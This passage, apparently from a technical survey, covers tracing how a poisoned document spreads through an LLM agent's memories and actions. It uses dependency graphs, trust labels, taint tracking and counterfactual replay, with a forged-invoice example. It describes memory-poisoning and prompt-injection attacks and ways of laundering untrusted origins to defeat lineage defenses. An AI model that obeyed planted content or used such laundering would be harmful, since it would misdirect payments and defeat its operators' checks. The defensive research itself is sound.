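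Warp handles a milder version of this problem, in programs that use the clock or random numbers, by recording those values and supplying them again when it reruns the program. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that such a program may have many possible repaired states, and that Warp may not produce the one closest to the original. Reusing a random number is harmless because the attack had no part in choosing it, but the model's original output in session 1 could carry the attack's influence because D was in the prompt that produced it.

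Selective replay for an agent therefore needs a check like Retro's on Alice's password entry, but this check must detect when two differently worded notes contain the same facts.

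## Building a dependency graph of an agent's run

Before a company can repair anything, it has to know which steps to examine. An ordinary log of tool calls shows what happened and when, but not what led to what, so someone has to add those links as edges to build a dependency graph. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) gives the example of two sessions with identical logs, in which the agent recalls a fact, drafts an email and sends it. In one session the recalled fact is a planted rule that caused the email, while in the other it is harmless and something else caused the email.

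### Nodes and edges

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 works and sets out a common vocabulary for such graphs. Most nodes are one of two kinds. An *evidence unit* has content that someone can compare with other content, such as a document, a memory or the account number in a payment call. An *execution unit* is an event with an actor and a start and end time, such as a tool call or a memory write. Many logs put a tool call and its result on one line, but the graph separates them.

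The survey defines nine types of edge in four families. They differ in how someone can establish them:

| Family | Edge types | How to establish the edge | Example from the forged invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural | Use, Generate, Update | Usually read it from the software's records | Session 1 used D and generated M1 |
| Derivation | Derive | Check whether one content is a reworking of the other | M1 restates the account number in D |
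| Causal | Trigger, Depend-on | Usually remove the source and run the step again | Without M1, the agent would not have closed the check |
| Support | Support, Contradict, Invalidate | Read both contents and judge them | The bank's records contradict M1 |

*Trigger* means the source caused a step to happen, and *Depend-on* means it changed how the step went. *Use* means only that the software supplied an item to a step, whether or not the item had any effect.

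### Influence is different from support

An input can influence a decision without justifying it. If the forged invoice had been marked urgent and the agent had skipped a routine approval as a result, the marking would have changed the decision, but urgency is not evidence that a payment is proper. A document can also support a decision without influencing it. A signed contract in the company's archive supports paying the account it names, even if the agent never opened the file.

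Wang, Zhang and colleagues judge support by taking the source's content as given. The forged invoice therefore supports M1 until someone shows that the invoice is false. The investigator then adds edges recording that new evidence contradicts the invoice and invalidates what relied on it. The causal edges stay, because the forgery still caused the payment.

Influence determines which claims a corrupted input may have affected, but support helps decide which of them can be kept. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair method that keeps a reachable claim if a source outside the affected set also backs it. The check is lenient, because one clean source for a travel plan's destination is enough to preserve the whole plan, even if its budget has no clean source. The method also accepts support from any memory that nobody has yet diagnosed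 as faulty, so a second, undiscovered forgery could preserve the conclusions of the first.

### Counting everything in the context as a parent

The simplest way to get edges is to treat everything in the model's context as a parent of everything the model then writes or does. Under this whole-context rule, a trace from D finds all six items in the forged invoice example, though D actually influenced only four. *Recall*, the share of influenced items that the trace finds, is 4/4, or 1. *Precision*, the share of found items that D influenced, is 4/6, or about 0.67.

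Precision gets worse as runs get longer, because agent runs have the same dependency explosion as long-running programs. Zhao (2026) notes in *GRADE* that if each of *n* steps depends on every earlier one, the graph has n(n − 1)/2 edges. A 40-step run then has 780 edges whatever the agent did, so the graph contains no information beyond the number of steps. Zhao also built graphs from recorded accesses to resources such as files and database rows, using six collections of agent runs. In the typical run of each collection, these graphs had between 0.1% and 1.8% as many edges as a graph linking each step to every earlier one.

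Perfect recall also requires a complete list of what was in the context, and search results are only part of that list. *MemoryDojo* (2026) traced planted memories that reached the model by other routes. In the memory system Letta, an email instruction planted in session 1 ended up in a block of core memory that the software always includes in the context, and it was still there before session 20. In another system, Memora, a search returned 12 facts, and the software added 7 past episodes linked to them. The planted episode was among those 7 and not in the search results.

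### Why order in time is not an edge

Drawing an edge from each step to the next, based only on their order in the log, can overstate how far a corrupted input spread. Suppose the agent in the example starts a fourth session with an empty context and retrieves none of its notes. Nothing from the forged invoice can reach that session through memory, yet a chain of time edges would mark all of it as affected. Wang, Zhang and colleagues therefore store time as a property of each node and never as an edge. The repair method of Wang, Yu and colleagues records sequence but ignores it when tracing contamination, because "occurring later is not evidence of contamination".

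Two events can be connected even if they happen far apart in time. *Structurally Close, Temporally Distant* (Hossain and Haldar, 2026) examined 360 runs in which an agent read planted instructions and had tools for sensitive actions, such as sending an email. Counted in the order they ran, typically 23 steps separated the planted text from the sensitive action. Adding shortcuts wherever the log recorded a link, for example between saving a note and reading it back, or between a tool that returned an ID and a later call that used it, reduced the typical distance to 12.

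However, these distances are a poor guide to influence, because the size of the reduction did not reliably predict whether an attack succeeded. The graph also kept its time edges, so every later event was still reachable from every earlier one.

### Using recorded and declared sources

A more selective graph uses only each item's recorded sources. Ordinary software can record these exactly; for example, it can list the notes that the weekly job merged into M3.

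Access records still don't show which inputs the model used when it made a choice. In one collection of database tasks, Zhao therefore had to link each important write to every earlier read. The agent can help by citing its sources. Suppose it cites D for M1 and the user's message for M2, then M1 for both actions in session 2, and M3 for the warehouse email. M2 then drops out of the reachable set. The email stays in because M3 contains both the delivery day and the false account number, and citing M3 doesn't show which of them the agent used.

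A citation is only the model's own account of what it did, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues warn that citations can include passages the model never drew on and leave out memories that shaped its actions. If the agent closes the check on the supplier's bank details without citing M1, the trace will miss that action.

| How the edges are obtained | Items reached from D | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
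| Everything in context | M1, M2, M3, A1, A2, A3 | 4/4 | 4/6 |
| Cited sources, all correct | M1, M3, A1, A2, A3 | 4/4 | 4/5 |
| Cited sources, with M1 left out for A2 | M1, M3, A1, A3 | 3/4 | 3/4 |

An extra edge makes the company recheck or discard good work, whereas a missing edge leaves a false memory in use.

### MemLineage: scoring each parent

Another option is to start with everything in the context and estimate how much each item contributed. Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, use such scores to stop agents from taking sensitive actions on the basis of untrusted memories. Their system attaches a record to every memory, containing:

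- an identifier, the content, the time of writing and a random number used only once
- the writer, which may be the user, an agent, a tool or an outside party
- a *hash*, or digital fingerprint, of the original source data and another of the prompt at the time of writing
- a trust level
- a list of parent memories, with a weight for each
- the writer's digital signature, which covers all the other fields

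MemLineage also adds a fingerprint of each record to an append-only log, using a design that browsers rely on to check website certificates. The log combines all its fingerprints into a single value, so anyone who has kept that value can detect a change to an old entry. When someone deletes a memory, the system adds a marker with the reason and keeps the original fingerprint, so an investigator can confirm that the memory existed. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found no reports of signing or similar protection among the tracing systems they compared.

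A signature proves who wrote a memory but not what the writer relied on. The agent in the example would have signed M1 correctly even though it contained a false account number. MemLineage addresses this with the parent weights, which run from 0 to 1. Ouyang and Hou offer three ways to set them. The coarse method gives every item in the context a weight of 1, which is the same as the whole-context rule. The judge method uses a second language model to estimate how much each parent influenced the new memory. The attention method measures how strongly the model's internal attention linked each parent to the new memory, so it requires access to the model's internals.

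The system then calculates a trust level for the new memory, *c*, from its parents, *p*:

trust(c) = max over parents p of 1[w(p,c) > τ] · trust(p)

Here w(p,c) is the weight of the edge and τ is a threshold that the operator chooses. The term 1[…] equals 1 if the weight exceeds τ and 0 otherwise. Despite the name, a higher trust value means a *less* safe memory: 0 is trusted, 1 is derived from trusted material, 2 is derived from untrusted material and 3 is external. A memory thus takes the highest trust value among the parents whose edge weights exceed τ.

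Suppose τ is 0.3, D has trust value 3 and the user's message has 0. A good judge might give D a weight of 0.9 for M1 and 0.1 for M2, and the user's message a weight of 0.9 for M2. M1 then gets the value 3, because D is a strong parent. M2 gets 0, because D's weight of 0.1 is below τ. If M1 is a strong parent of the summary, M3, then M3 also gets 3. That value is right for the account number in the summary, but it also applies to the delivery day. Even perfect scoring of whole memories would leave the warehouse email in the reachable set.

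Ouyang and Hou prove a property they call Untrusted-Path Persistence. If a chain of memories starts from one with a trust value of at least 2, and every edge in the chain is above the threshold, then the last memory also has a value of at least 2. Each such edge includes the parent's value in the maximum that sets the child's value, so values cannot fall along the chain. The theorem does not apply if the judge gives one of the edges too low a weight.

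### How a higher threshold loses the trail

A high threshold is lenient, because fewer edges count and the untrusted label disappears sooner. Ouyang and Hou show this with a judge whose confidence falls each time the agent rewrites the material. The weight of edge K is 0.9 · 0.7^(K − 1), so the first edge weighs 0.9 and the fifth about 0.216. Because the weights fall along the chain, whether the label survives depends on the last edge.

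| Edges in the chain | Weight of the last edge | Highest tested threshold that keeps the label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.630 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.441 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.216 | 0.10 |

The introduction to *MemLineage* gives 0.30 as the highest threshold that works for one edge and 0.10 as the highest for five. The 0.30 is too low, because the results show that 0.50 also works for one edge, and the formula allows any threshold below 0.9. For five edges, the formula allows any threshold below about 0.216. An operator who tests a threshold on a single summary could therefore choose one that fails badly after a few rounds of summarizing.

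A memory with no strong parent gets the value 0, the same as the user's own words. Ouyang and Hou chose this default so that the system would not invent untrusted ancestors, but it also treats missing evidence as a clean history. In their tests, the system missed an untrusted memory when the agent failed to declare it as a parent, and when its weight was 0.20 and the threshold 0.3. It caught the memory at a weight of 0.50. A stricter setting refuses any sensitive action based on a memory with no recorded parents. This prevents the first failure, but would also block one of four harmless test tasks, in which the user had directly stored an instruction to send an email.

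The main results mostly confirm that the rule works as designed. In a test with fixed inputs, MemLineage stopped all three types of attack, while signatures alone stopped one. That test used the coarse method, so no judge had to pick out the true parents. The threshold test used a scripted judge that returned preset weights. Neither test measured how accurately a real model would score the edges, and Ouyang and Hou left testing the attention method for later. They also ran some trials with live models, and in one workflow GPT-5.3-Codex carried out the unwanted action in 5 of 20 trials without a defense and in none with MemLineage.

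### Tracing backward from a failure

A dependency graph can also help find the bad input. *AGENTTRACE* (Wang, 2026) presents a tool that starts from a visible error in the log of several cooperating agents. The tool collects the parents of the failed step, then their parents, and so on up to a set depth. It then ranks these steps by how likely each is to be the original cause.

AgentTrace draws edges between consecutive actions by the same agent, between sending and receiving a message, and between producing and using a piece of data. In one example, an agent writes code with a single equals sign where it needs two, a reviewer approves it, and the program fails when another agent runs it. AgentTrace correctly picked the step that introduced the mistake, while GPT-4 picked the one where the program failed.

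Wang tested AgentTrace on 550 synthetic failures in ten fields, such as software development and customer service. Each run had 8 to 15 steps and one planted error. AgentTrace ranked the faulty step first in 94.9% of cases, compared with 68.5% for GPT-4, now an old model. It took 0.12 seconds on average, compared with 8.3 for GPT-4.

Most of that accuracy came from a step's position in the run. Position alone gave 87.3%, while the pattern of links alone gave 34.5%. Wang had planted 60% of the errors at step 2 or 3, which gave an advantage to any method that favors early steps. Also, 61% of the edges only followed the order of one agent's actions. Wang argues that early decisions shape everything that follows in real systems too. The tool also found 92.7% of the errors planted at step 7 or later. Even so, the benchmark is weak evidence that the graph itself finds causes, particularly in real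 incidents with several causes or incomplete logs.

Zhao ran a stricter check on a related task, predicting which runs would fail. The check compared each real graph with an altered copy in which every step had the same number of parents but the edges led to different earlier steps. After correction for multiple tests, the real graphs did not predict failure clearly better than the altered copies in any of the six collections. Good predictions from a graph therefore don't prove that its edges are right. Correct edges can still be useful for tracing, which depends on knowing which earlier steps are the parents.

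### Laundering an untrusted origin

Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, objects that an attacker can manipulate the derivation history itself. Louck describes three ways for untrusted content to lose its origin:

- **Summaries:** The agent rewrites the content in its own words, and the link to the source disappears.
- **Trusted-tool echoes:** A trusted tool returns content that an attacker supplied, and the result looks as if it came from the tool.
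- **Forged corroboration:** Several planted items agree with one another, which looks like independent confirmation.

Louck tested a defense modeled on MemLineage with eight language models. Laundered content still led to the harmful action in 47% of cases, compared with 68% without a defense. The defense did resist forged corroboration, because each planted item kept its link to an untrusted source.

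In a smaller test with three models, Louck changed the lineage defense's default to refuse any action whose history was unclear. The success rate of attacks through summaries fell from 78% to 0%, but the rate for tool echoes stayed at 74%, because the link to the trusted tool was genuine. The stricter default also blocked every legitimate action with an unclear history.

Whether a dependency graph still links a summary to its source depends on how the system gets its edges. Louck's version assumes that rewriting breaks the link. In a test by Ouyang and Hou, the coarse method kept the link between an outside document and the agent's summary of it, because the document was in the context when the agent wrote the summary. The link is more likely to be lost in graphs that rely on a judge's scores or the agent's own citations.

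Louck's remedy is for the system to assign each memory a fixed authority when writing it, based on the channel the content came through and not on any claim the content makes to be trustworthy. Anything made from untrusted content is also untrusted, including the output of a tool that had any untrusted input. An action based on an untrusted value can go ahead only if at least two independent trusted sources confirm the value, or if the user approves that exact action.

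With this rule, no attack succeeded in 192 trials of each laundering method, and every properly confirmed legitimate action went through. Louck also used a computer to check every reachable state of a small model of the system, with three memory slots and up to two sessions, and found no violation. The guarantee depends on each channel being labeled correctly and on the sources being independent. When Louck simulated an attacker who controlled two independent trusted sources, 67% of attacks succeeded. The rule controls only actions, so false memories can still affect ordinary answers.

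An origin label can stop a payment, but it is too general to trace one forged document. If the company's agent has read a thousand outside invoices, the notes it made from them all have the same untrusted label. Once D turns out to be a forgery, the investigator needs the edges that lead from D. Louck's treatment of tools suggests that every such graph should include edges from a tool's inputs to its output, so that the trail from D continues even when a trusted tool repeats the false account number.

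## Following the corrupted content from source to action

A dependency graph can show that the agent had the forged invoice, D, in its context when it made a payment, but not whether anything from D ended up in the payment. Security engineers follow the content itself with *taint tracking*. A program attaches a *taint label* to data from an untrusted source and copies the label onto whatever it makes from that data. If labeled data reaches a sink, such as a payment, the program can block the action or record where the data came from.

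### Taint tracking in ordinary programs

Suppose a payment program with no language model reads the account number from D. *Harnessing the Power of LLM to Support Binary Taint Analysis* (2023) sets out the usual rules, under which the label spreads through assignments and calculations. A copy of the number carries the label, and so does a check digit computed from it. Overwriting the number with a safe value clears the label. A program can also make data safe by checking it, but many trackers ignore such checks because there are too many kinds to model, and this causes false alarms.

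These rules track only values, so they miss implicit influence, such as when an "urgent" marking makes the program skip an approval. A tracker can catch this by labeling everything the program does after checking for the marking, but the labels then spread very quickly. Many practical trackers, including TaintDroid for Android phones, don't track implicit influence.

A taint tracker needs the program's code to determine which values affect which others. A call to a language model has no such code. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (2026) explains that taint analysis relies on a summary of how each function turns inputs into outputs, and that a model call doesn't provide one. The tracker can drop all the labels, which means it can no longer trace the corrupted content, or it can put every input's label on the output. Searching the output for the original text doesn't help if the model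 has reworded it.

Copying every label adds few unnecessary ones in a single call. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sightline*, studied prompts from 2,103 families of open-source repositories and found that only 12–14% of the inputs had no visible effect on the output. But an agent makes call after call with a growing prompt, so unnecessary labels accumulate, which security researchers call *label creep*. Label creep is worst in trackers that treat the agent as a single process. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) describes one that labels secret data inside the operating system. After a tool passes labeled data to the agent, the agent and every command it later starts carry the label.

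### FIDES: how labels join

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present FIDES, a Microsoft system that labels an agent's messages, tool results and tool arguments while it runs. The simplest labels are T for trusted and U for untrusted. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result gets the *join* of their labels, written ⊔, which is the more cautious of the two:

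T ⊔ T = T, T ⊔ U = U, U ⊔ U = U

A more detailed label lists everyone who could have written the data. The join is then the union of the lists, so {A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C, D}. For secrecy, the label lists who may read the data, and the join is the intersection. With the same two lists, only B and C may read the combined text.

A model's reply takes the join of the labels on everything in its prompt. If the history holds *n* messages with labels ℓ₁ to ℓₙ, the label of the next reply is

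ℓ₁ ⊔ ℓ₂ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ

If any part of an expression is untrusted (U), the whole expression is untrusted, and no later message can make it trusted (T) again. After the agent in the example opens D, everything it writes in that session is untrusted, including its note about Tuesday deliveries.

Costa and colleagues measured how this affects task completion on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. They compared a basic agent, which has a single label for its whole context, with FIDES. The checks block certain actions when data is labeled untrusted or secret. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when nobody was attacking. The model was GPT-4o, which is now old.

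| Tasks | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

The basic agent lost most of its usefulness in banking and Slack. Travel was an exception because the rules allowed many travel tools to run in an untrusted context.

FIDES does better elsewhere by keeping untrusted content out of the main model's context. When a tool result would change the context's label, FIDES stores the result in a variable and shows the main model only the variable's name. The main model can pass that name to another tool. It can also use an isolated second model, which has no tools, to extract something from the variable, and the answer goes into a new variable with its own label. When the main model's next step depends on what a document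 contains, the isolated model can give it a yes-or-no answer, which leaves an attacker little room to insert instructions.

### CaMeL: a plan that the software can follow

CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, separates the two models more strictly. Simon Willison, who proposed the two-model design it builds on, explains CaMeL in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). The planning model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python, and never reads the untrusted data. In Willison's example, the user asks the agent to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder. The program fetches the email, has the isolated model extract the address, and passes it to the sending tool. The software that runs the program records that the address came from the email, so it treats the address as untrusted too and can ask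 the user before sending anything.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that each value in CaMeL carries a list of its sources and of the people who may read it, and that the software maintains a graph of how data moves between values. Ordinary taint tracking works again for most of the run because there is code to follow, except in calls to the isolated model, whose output can still be false. A forged invoice could not change the plan, but it could supply the account number that the plan uses.

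### What the labels offer an investigator

FIDES and CaMeL are designed to block bad actions, but their records could also help someone who discovers a forgery later. A list of sources is much better for this than a plain U, which is too general, like the origin labels in the previous section. The union rule for writers works equally well for documents, so M1, the note on the account, could carry the label {D}. M2, the delivery note, could carry {u}, where u is the user's message, and M3, the summary of both notes, could carry {D, u}. A search for D would then return the reachable set directly.

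Separation also makes that set smaller. An isolated call receives only the variables that the main model passes to it, much as each of BEEP's browser units had its own inputs. If one isolated call writes M1 from D and another writes M2 from the user's message, M2 does not get D's label. The warehouse email, A3, still gets that label because the agent wrote it from M3.

Labels can even reveal some implicit influence if the decision is written into the plan. *SPA* (2026) describes a system for agents that persist across queries. When a plan contains a branch, every step inside it inherits the label of the data that decided the branch:

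label of step = label of its inputs ⊔ label of the condition

If the plan includes a rule to close the bank-details check (A2) when M1 lists the account as verified, A2 inherits D's label even though it contains none of D's text. If the main model instead chooses A2 after reading M1, the plan has no branch to label. A2 still gets the context's label, but so does everything else the agent does afterward.

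Investigators also face label creep in the isolated calls. Xu and colleagues reduce it by using a model's internal attention to estimate which inputs influenced each output. When set to miss about 1% of real flows, their tool removed 44% to 66% of false flows, depending on the model. In a test on an agent under attack, with the limit on missed flows set at 5%, it removed half of the label creep.

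### NeuroTaint: keeping labels with memories

To connect the payment to D, a tracker has to keep its labels from one session to the next. NeuroTaint, the tracker that Cai and colleagues built, does this. It records the run as it happens and analyzes the log afterward, in these steps:

1. It labels the result of every source, such as a web search or an email, with an identifier, the source event and a confidence score.
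2. When the agent stores a memory, NeuroTaint saves the labels alongside it. At the end of the session it also saves the whole graph to disk.
3. When a later session retrieves the memory, NeuroTaint restores its labels. Retrieval alone doesn't count as influence.
4. At each sink, it collects every source whose label leads there and compares the source's content with the arguments of the call, using up to four checks.
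5. If the checks find nothing, it asks a language model whether the agent would have made the call without the source.

Ouyang and Hou also keep lineage with each memory in MemLineage, but NeuroTaint adds the comparison of content.

### Four comparisons and a question

Let *s* be the source text and *a* an argument of the sink call. The cheapest check looks for a unique marker, κ, that NeuroTaint adds to the source when the agent reads it:

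σ₁ = 1 if κ appears in *a*, and 0 otherwise

A match is strong evidence because the marker is too unusual to appear by chance. However, the marker changes what the agent reads, and an operator has to add it before anyone knows the document is forged. A summary that cuts off the end of a document would also lose a marker placed there, although Cai and colleagues argue that the marker would survive.

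The next check measures how much wording the two texts share. It uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of units that appears in both texts in the same order, possibly with gaps:

σ₂ = |LCS(*s*, *a*)| / min(|*s*|, |*a*|)

NeuroTaint reports a match when the ratio is 0.15 or higher. Suppose D contains "account 4471 is new and verified" and M1 contains "supplier's account is now 4471, verified". Each phrase has six words, and the longest common subsequence has three, for instance "account", "is" and "verified". The ratio is 3/6 = 0.5, which is above the threshold. The formula doesn't specify which unit to count, such as words or characters. The choice matters because a long web page contains the letters of almost any short phrase in the right order, so counting characters would make nearly everything match.

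For content that the agent has completely reworded, NeuroTaint turns each text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then measures the angle between the two lists, treated as vectors:

σ₃ = e(*s*) · e(*a*) / (‖e(*s*)‖ ‖e(*a*)‖)

The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way and near 0 when the texts have little in common. The threshold is normally 0.60, but 0.85 for content retrieved from memory. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) warns that this kind of comparison fails on short or restructured text, and many tool arguments are short.

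A long document causes a different difficulty, because one planted paragraph hardly affects the embedding of a whole page. The last comparison therefore splits the source into chunks of a few sentences, c₁, c₂ and so on, and takes the best match:

σ₄ = max over i of [e(cᵢ) · e(*a*) / (‖e(cᵢ)‖ ‖e(*a*)‖)]

It uses the same similarity threshold, plus a minimum coverage of 0.10.

If all four comparisons fail, NeuroTaint prepares a second version of the history in which neutral text, such as "No relevant information found", replaces the source. It then uses a language model to predict from both versions whether the agent would still have made the call. If the model predicts that it wouldn't have, NeuroTaint reports implicit influence. When several sources lead to the same sink, it checks each in turn. NeuroTaint doesn't rerun the agent, so both the prediction and its confidence score are the model's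 estimates.

### Content matching on the forged invoice

An investigator who knows that D is false can use the same comparisons on memories and actions. The account number appears in M1, M3 and the payment, A1, so a search for it finds all three. The search misses A2, where the influence was implicit. Its recall is 3/4 and its precision is 3/3.

Matching also clears the warehouse email, which contains the delivery day but not the account number, and so has nothing from D in it. The graphs in the previous section could not clear the email because they linked it to M3 as a whole.

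Matching works well here because few texts contain the same account number. If D had also mentioned Tuesday deliveries, matching would have flagged M2 and the warehouse email, although both came from the user. Matching also can't identify which of two documents supplied the number if both contain it. Shared wording is weaker evidence when the copied content is ordinary prose. Xu and colleagues tested a similar measure, the longest unbroken run of shared characters, and it scored 14 to 16 points below their attention-based tool on a 100-point accuracy scale.

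### TaintBench

Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on TaintBench, their own benchmark of 400 scenarios, 20 for each of 20 agent frameworks. The source is meant to influence the sink in only half of the scenarios. The agent ran on GPT-4.1 mini, and a scenario counted as detected if NeuroTaint flagged it in at least three of five runs.

NeuroTaint found 187 of the 200 real flows (recall 0.935) and raised 16 false alarms (precision 0.921). Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.928, compared with 0.522 for FIDES. The table groups the real flows by the kind of evidence a detector needs to find them.

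| Evidence needed | Real flows | Found by NeuroTaint | Found by FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact marker | 15 | 15 | 9 |
| Shared wording | 45 | 45 | 36 |
| Similar meaning | 85 | 75 | 40 |
| Match with one part of the source | 15 | 15 | 6 |
| Effect of removing the source | 40 | 37 | 17 |

FIDES did especially badly when influence crossed between sessions or agents, finding 5 of 30 such flows, while NeuroTaint found 28. It also flagged 94 of 140 harmless scenarios in which a source and a sink appeared together but no influence passed between them. The comparison is somewhat unfair because FIDES is designed to block risky paths, not to determine afterward which ones carried influence.

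Cai and colleagues call these groups ablation results, but an ablation would switch off one check at a time, and all the checks were running here. We can still estimate roughly from the table that dropping the final question would cut recall from 0.935 to 0.75, if no other check could have found the 37 flows in the last row.

The benchmark also suits NeuroTaint, because the benchmark's five groups of real flows correspond one to one to the tool's four comparisons and final question. Any kind of influence that the designers didn't think of would be missing from both. On two older benchmarks from other researchers, the two systems scored almost the same, though those benchmarks label unsafe actions rather than influence.

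The labels come from each scenario's design, not from what happened in each run. Two authors reviewed every scenario template and some sample runs. But when Claude Opus 4.6 replaced GPT-4.1 mini as the agent's model, NeuroTaint's measured recall fell to 0.547. The stronger model appears to have stopped some attacks before they reached the sink, but those scenarios still counted as real flows that NeuroTaint had missed.

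### How many alerts would be right

Half of TaintBench's scenarios contain a real flow, but the share in a company's logs would usually be far lower. NeuroTaint raised false alarms on 16 of the 200 harmless scenarios, a false-positive rate of 8%. Suppose an auditor uses it to check 10,000 pairs of sources and sinks, of which 100 (1%) are real flows. NeuroTaint would find about 94 of these. It would also flag 8% of the other 9,900 pairs, or 792, so only about 11% of its alerts would be right.

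That figure depends on how many of the harmless pairs are hard to judge. NeuroTaint wrongly flagged all 14 scenarios where the output covered the same topic as the source without drawing on it, and these made up 14 of its 16 false alarms. It made one mistake on the 180 plainer harmless scenarios. If every harmless pair in the company's logs were of the plainer kind, about 63% of the alerts would be right.

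A second model can filter the alerts. When Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed all 203, it rejected the 16 false ones and 8 of the real ones. But Cai and colleagues asked it whether each action was unsafe, not whether the source had influenced it. An investigator who used this filter could miss influenced actions that look harmless, such as closing a routine check.

An investigator who already knows which document is false can do better by comparing it only with the items in its reachable set. If a fifth of those items were influenced, the same error rates would make about 75% of the alerts correct. This estimate may be optimistic, because many of the items reachable from a forged invoice will concern the same supplier, and NeuroTaint's errors were in same-topic cases.

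## Testing influence by removing the input and running again

Content matching can't find implicit influence, such as the effect of the forged invoice, D, on the closing of the bank-details check (A2). An investigator can test for such an effect by removing the suspect input and running the agent again. The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes the general method, which is to delete, replace or neutralize one event, run the agent again from that point, and compare the outcomes. NeuroTaint only has a language model predict the result of such a comparison, while the investigator actually runs it.

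A model can respond differently to the same prompt, so the investigator has to compare how often the agent takes an action with the input and with something neutral in its place, keeping everything else the same. The input has *counterfactual influence* on the action if the two rates differ.

### Running one step again

To test a single decision, the investigator proceeds as follows:

1. Recover the exact prompt behind the decision, along with the model version and settings.
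2. Make a second copy of the prompt in which neutral text replaces the suspect input.
3. Decide which outputs will count as the same action.
4. Run both versions many times without executing any of the calls that the model proposes.
5. Compare how often the action occurs in each version.

The original prompt needs repeated runs too, because the log records only one outcome, which may have been unusual. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) points out that hosted models can give different outputs for the same prompt even at the setting meant to remove randomness, partly because the arithmetic changes with the number of requests processed together. Shah's tool therefore reports how often a replay reproduces the recorded action.

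The choice of replacement affects what the test measures. If the investigator deletes D, the agent may try to open the file again or report that it is missing, which doesn't show whether the false account number influenced it. A better replacement keeps the supplier's name, the amount and the layout but leaves the bank details blank. An invoice with the real account number would instead show what the agent should have done.

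The investigator also needs a rule for deciding when two actions match. *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a strict rule: two tool calls match only if they use the same tool with the same arguments, ignoring formatting, so a payment to a different account counts as a different action. For notes like M2, the investigator still has to compare meaning rather than wording.

A one-step test can't send money, because the software records the proposed payment and stops. Longer reruns need results from tools. Recorded results are enough if the agent makes the same calls as before, but if it instead emails the supplier to ask for bank details, the log contains no reply and someone has to simulate one. Shah used simulated tools throughout and left tools with real side effects to future work.

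### One step or the rest of the run

A rerun can also continue to the end. *CausalFlow* (2026) describes a method that changes one step of a failed run and executes every later step again, looking for changes that turn the failure into a success. This captures effects that develop over several steps, but the original run and the rerun soon stop being comparable. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, tried to build matched pairs of runs for a web agent by removing the agent's chosen action from its list of options. After a single step, the runs in each pair had diverged too much for a meaningful comparison.

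Shah identifies another problem with rerunning the agent to the end. Suppose the agent looks up a delivery date at step 1 and decides to pay at step 2. A rerun from step 1 also makes the model decide again at step 2, so sometimes it won't pay, and the harmless lookup will seem to have caused the original payment. Shah's solution is to find the last step at which a rerun changes the outcome by more than chance would explain. In a synthetic three-step test where the middle step was decisive, this rule picked that step.

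Testing one step at a time avoids both problems, but it can miss influence that has already spread to other parts of the prompt. If the agent wrote "the supplier's new account is 4471" after reading D, it may still pay that account when the investigator replaces D but leaves that sentence in place. Aghzal and colleagues saw this when they corrupted the list of page elements their agent was choosing from. In half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same value earlier and recovered it from its own history. An investigator therefore has to find every passage that derives from D, using the dependency graph or a content search, and replace them all.

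In the original example, the agent pays in session 2, where the prompt contains the note M1 but not D. The investigator can test D's effect on M1 and M1's effect on the payment separately. Suppose the agent writes the false account into M1 in 19 of 20 runs with D and in no runs without it, a difference of 0.95. Suppose also that M1 raises the rate of payment by 0.8. If D can affect the payment only through M1, it raises the rate by 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. This calculation would be wrong if session 2 had also retrieved M3, which contains the same account number, because D could then affect the payment through M3 as well.

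### From rates to the payment that happened

For a simpler calculation, suppose the agent reads D and pays in the same session. It makes a payment in 18 of 20 runs with D. When the bank details are blank, it usually asks for them, but in 2 of 20 runs it pays an older account that it finds elsewhere in the prompt. The effect of D on the rate of payment is

18/20 − 2/20 = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8

The company may also want to know whether the payment that actually happened would have happened without D. Causal theorists call the chance that it would not have the *probability of necessity*. To calculate it, assume first that D never prevents a payment. The 10% of runs that pay without D would then also pay with it. Of the 90% that pay with D, the other 80 percentage points pay only because of it. The probability of necessity is therefore

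(0.9 − 0.1) / 0.9 ≈ 0.89

If D sometimes prevented a payment, fewer of the runs that pay with D would also pay without it, so the true figure would lie between 0.89 and 1. The calculation also assumes that the replacement changes only the suspect content, that the model behaves as it did on the day of the original payment, and that this payment was an ordinary result of that prompt.

Twenty runs leave a lot of sampling error. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.52 to 0.90 for the difference and about 0.58 to 0.97 for the probability of necessity. The test is good evidence that D mattered, but it doesn't measure precisely how much. Estimating the difference to within about 0.05 would take around 280 runs of each version.

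The result also depends on how the investigator defines the action. If the investigator counted only payments to the forger's account, and that account number appeared nowhere else in the prompt, the rate without D would probably be zero, which would make the estimated necessity 1.

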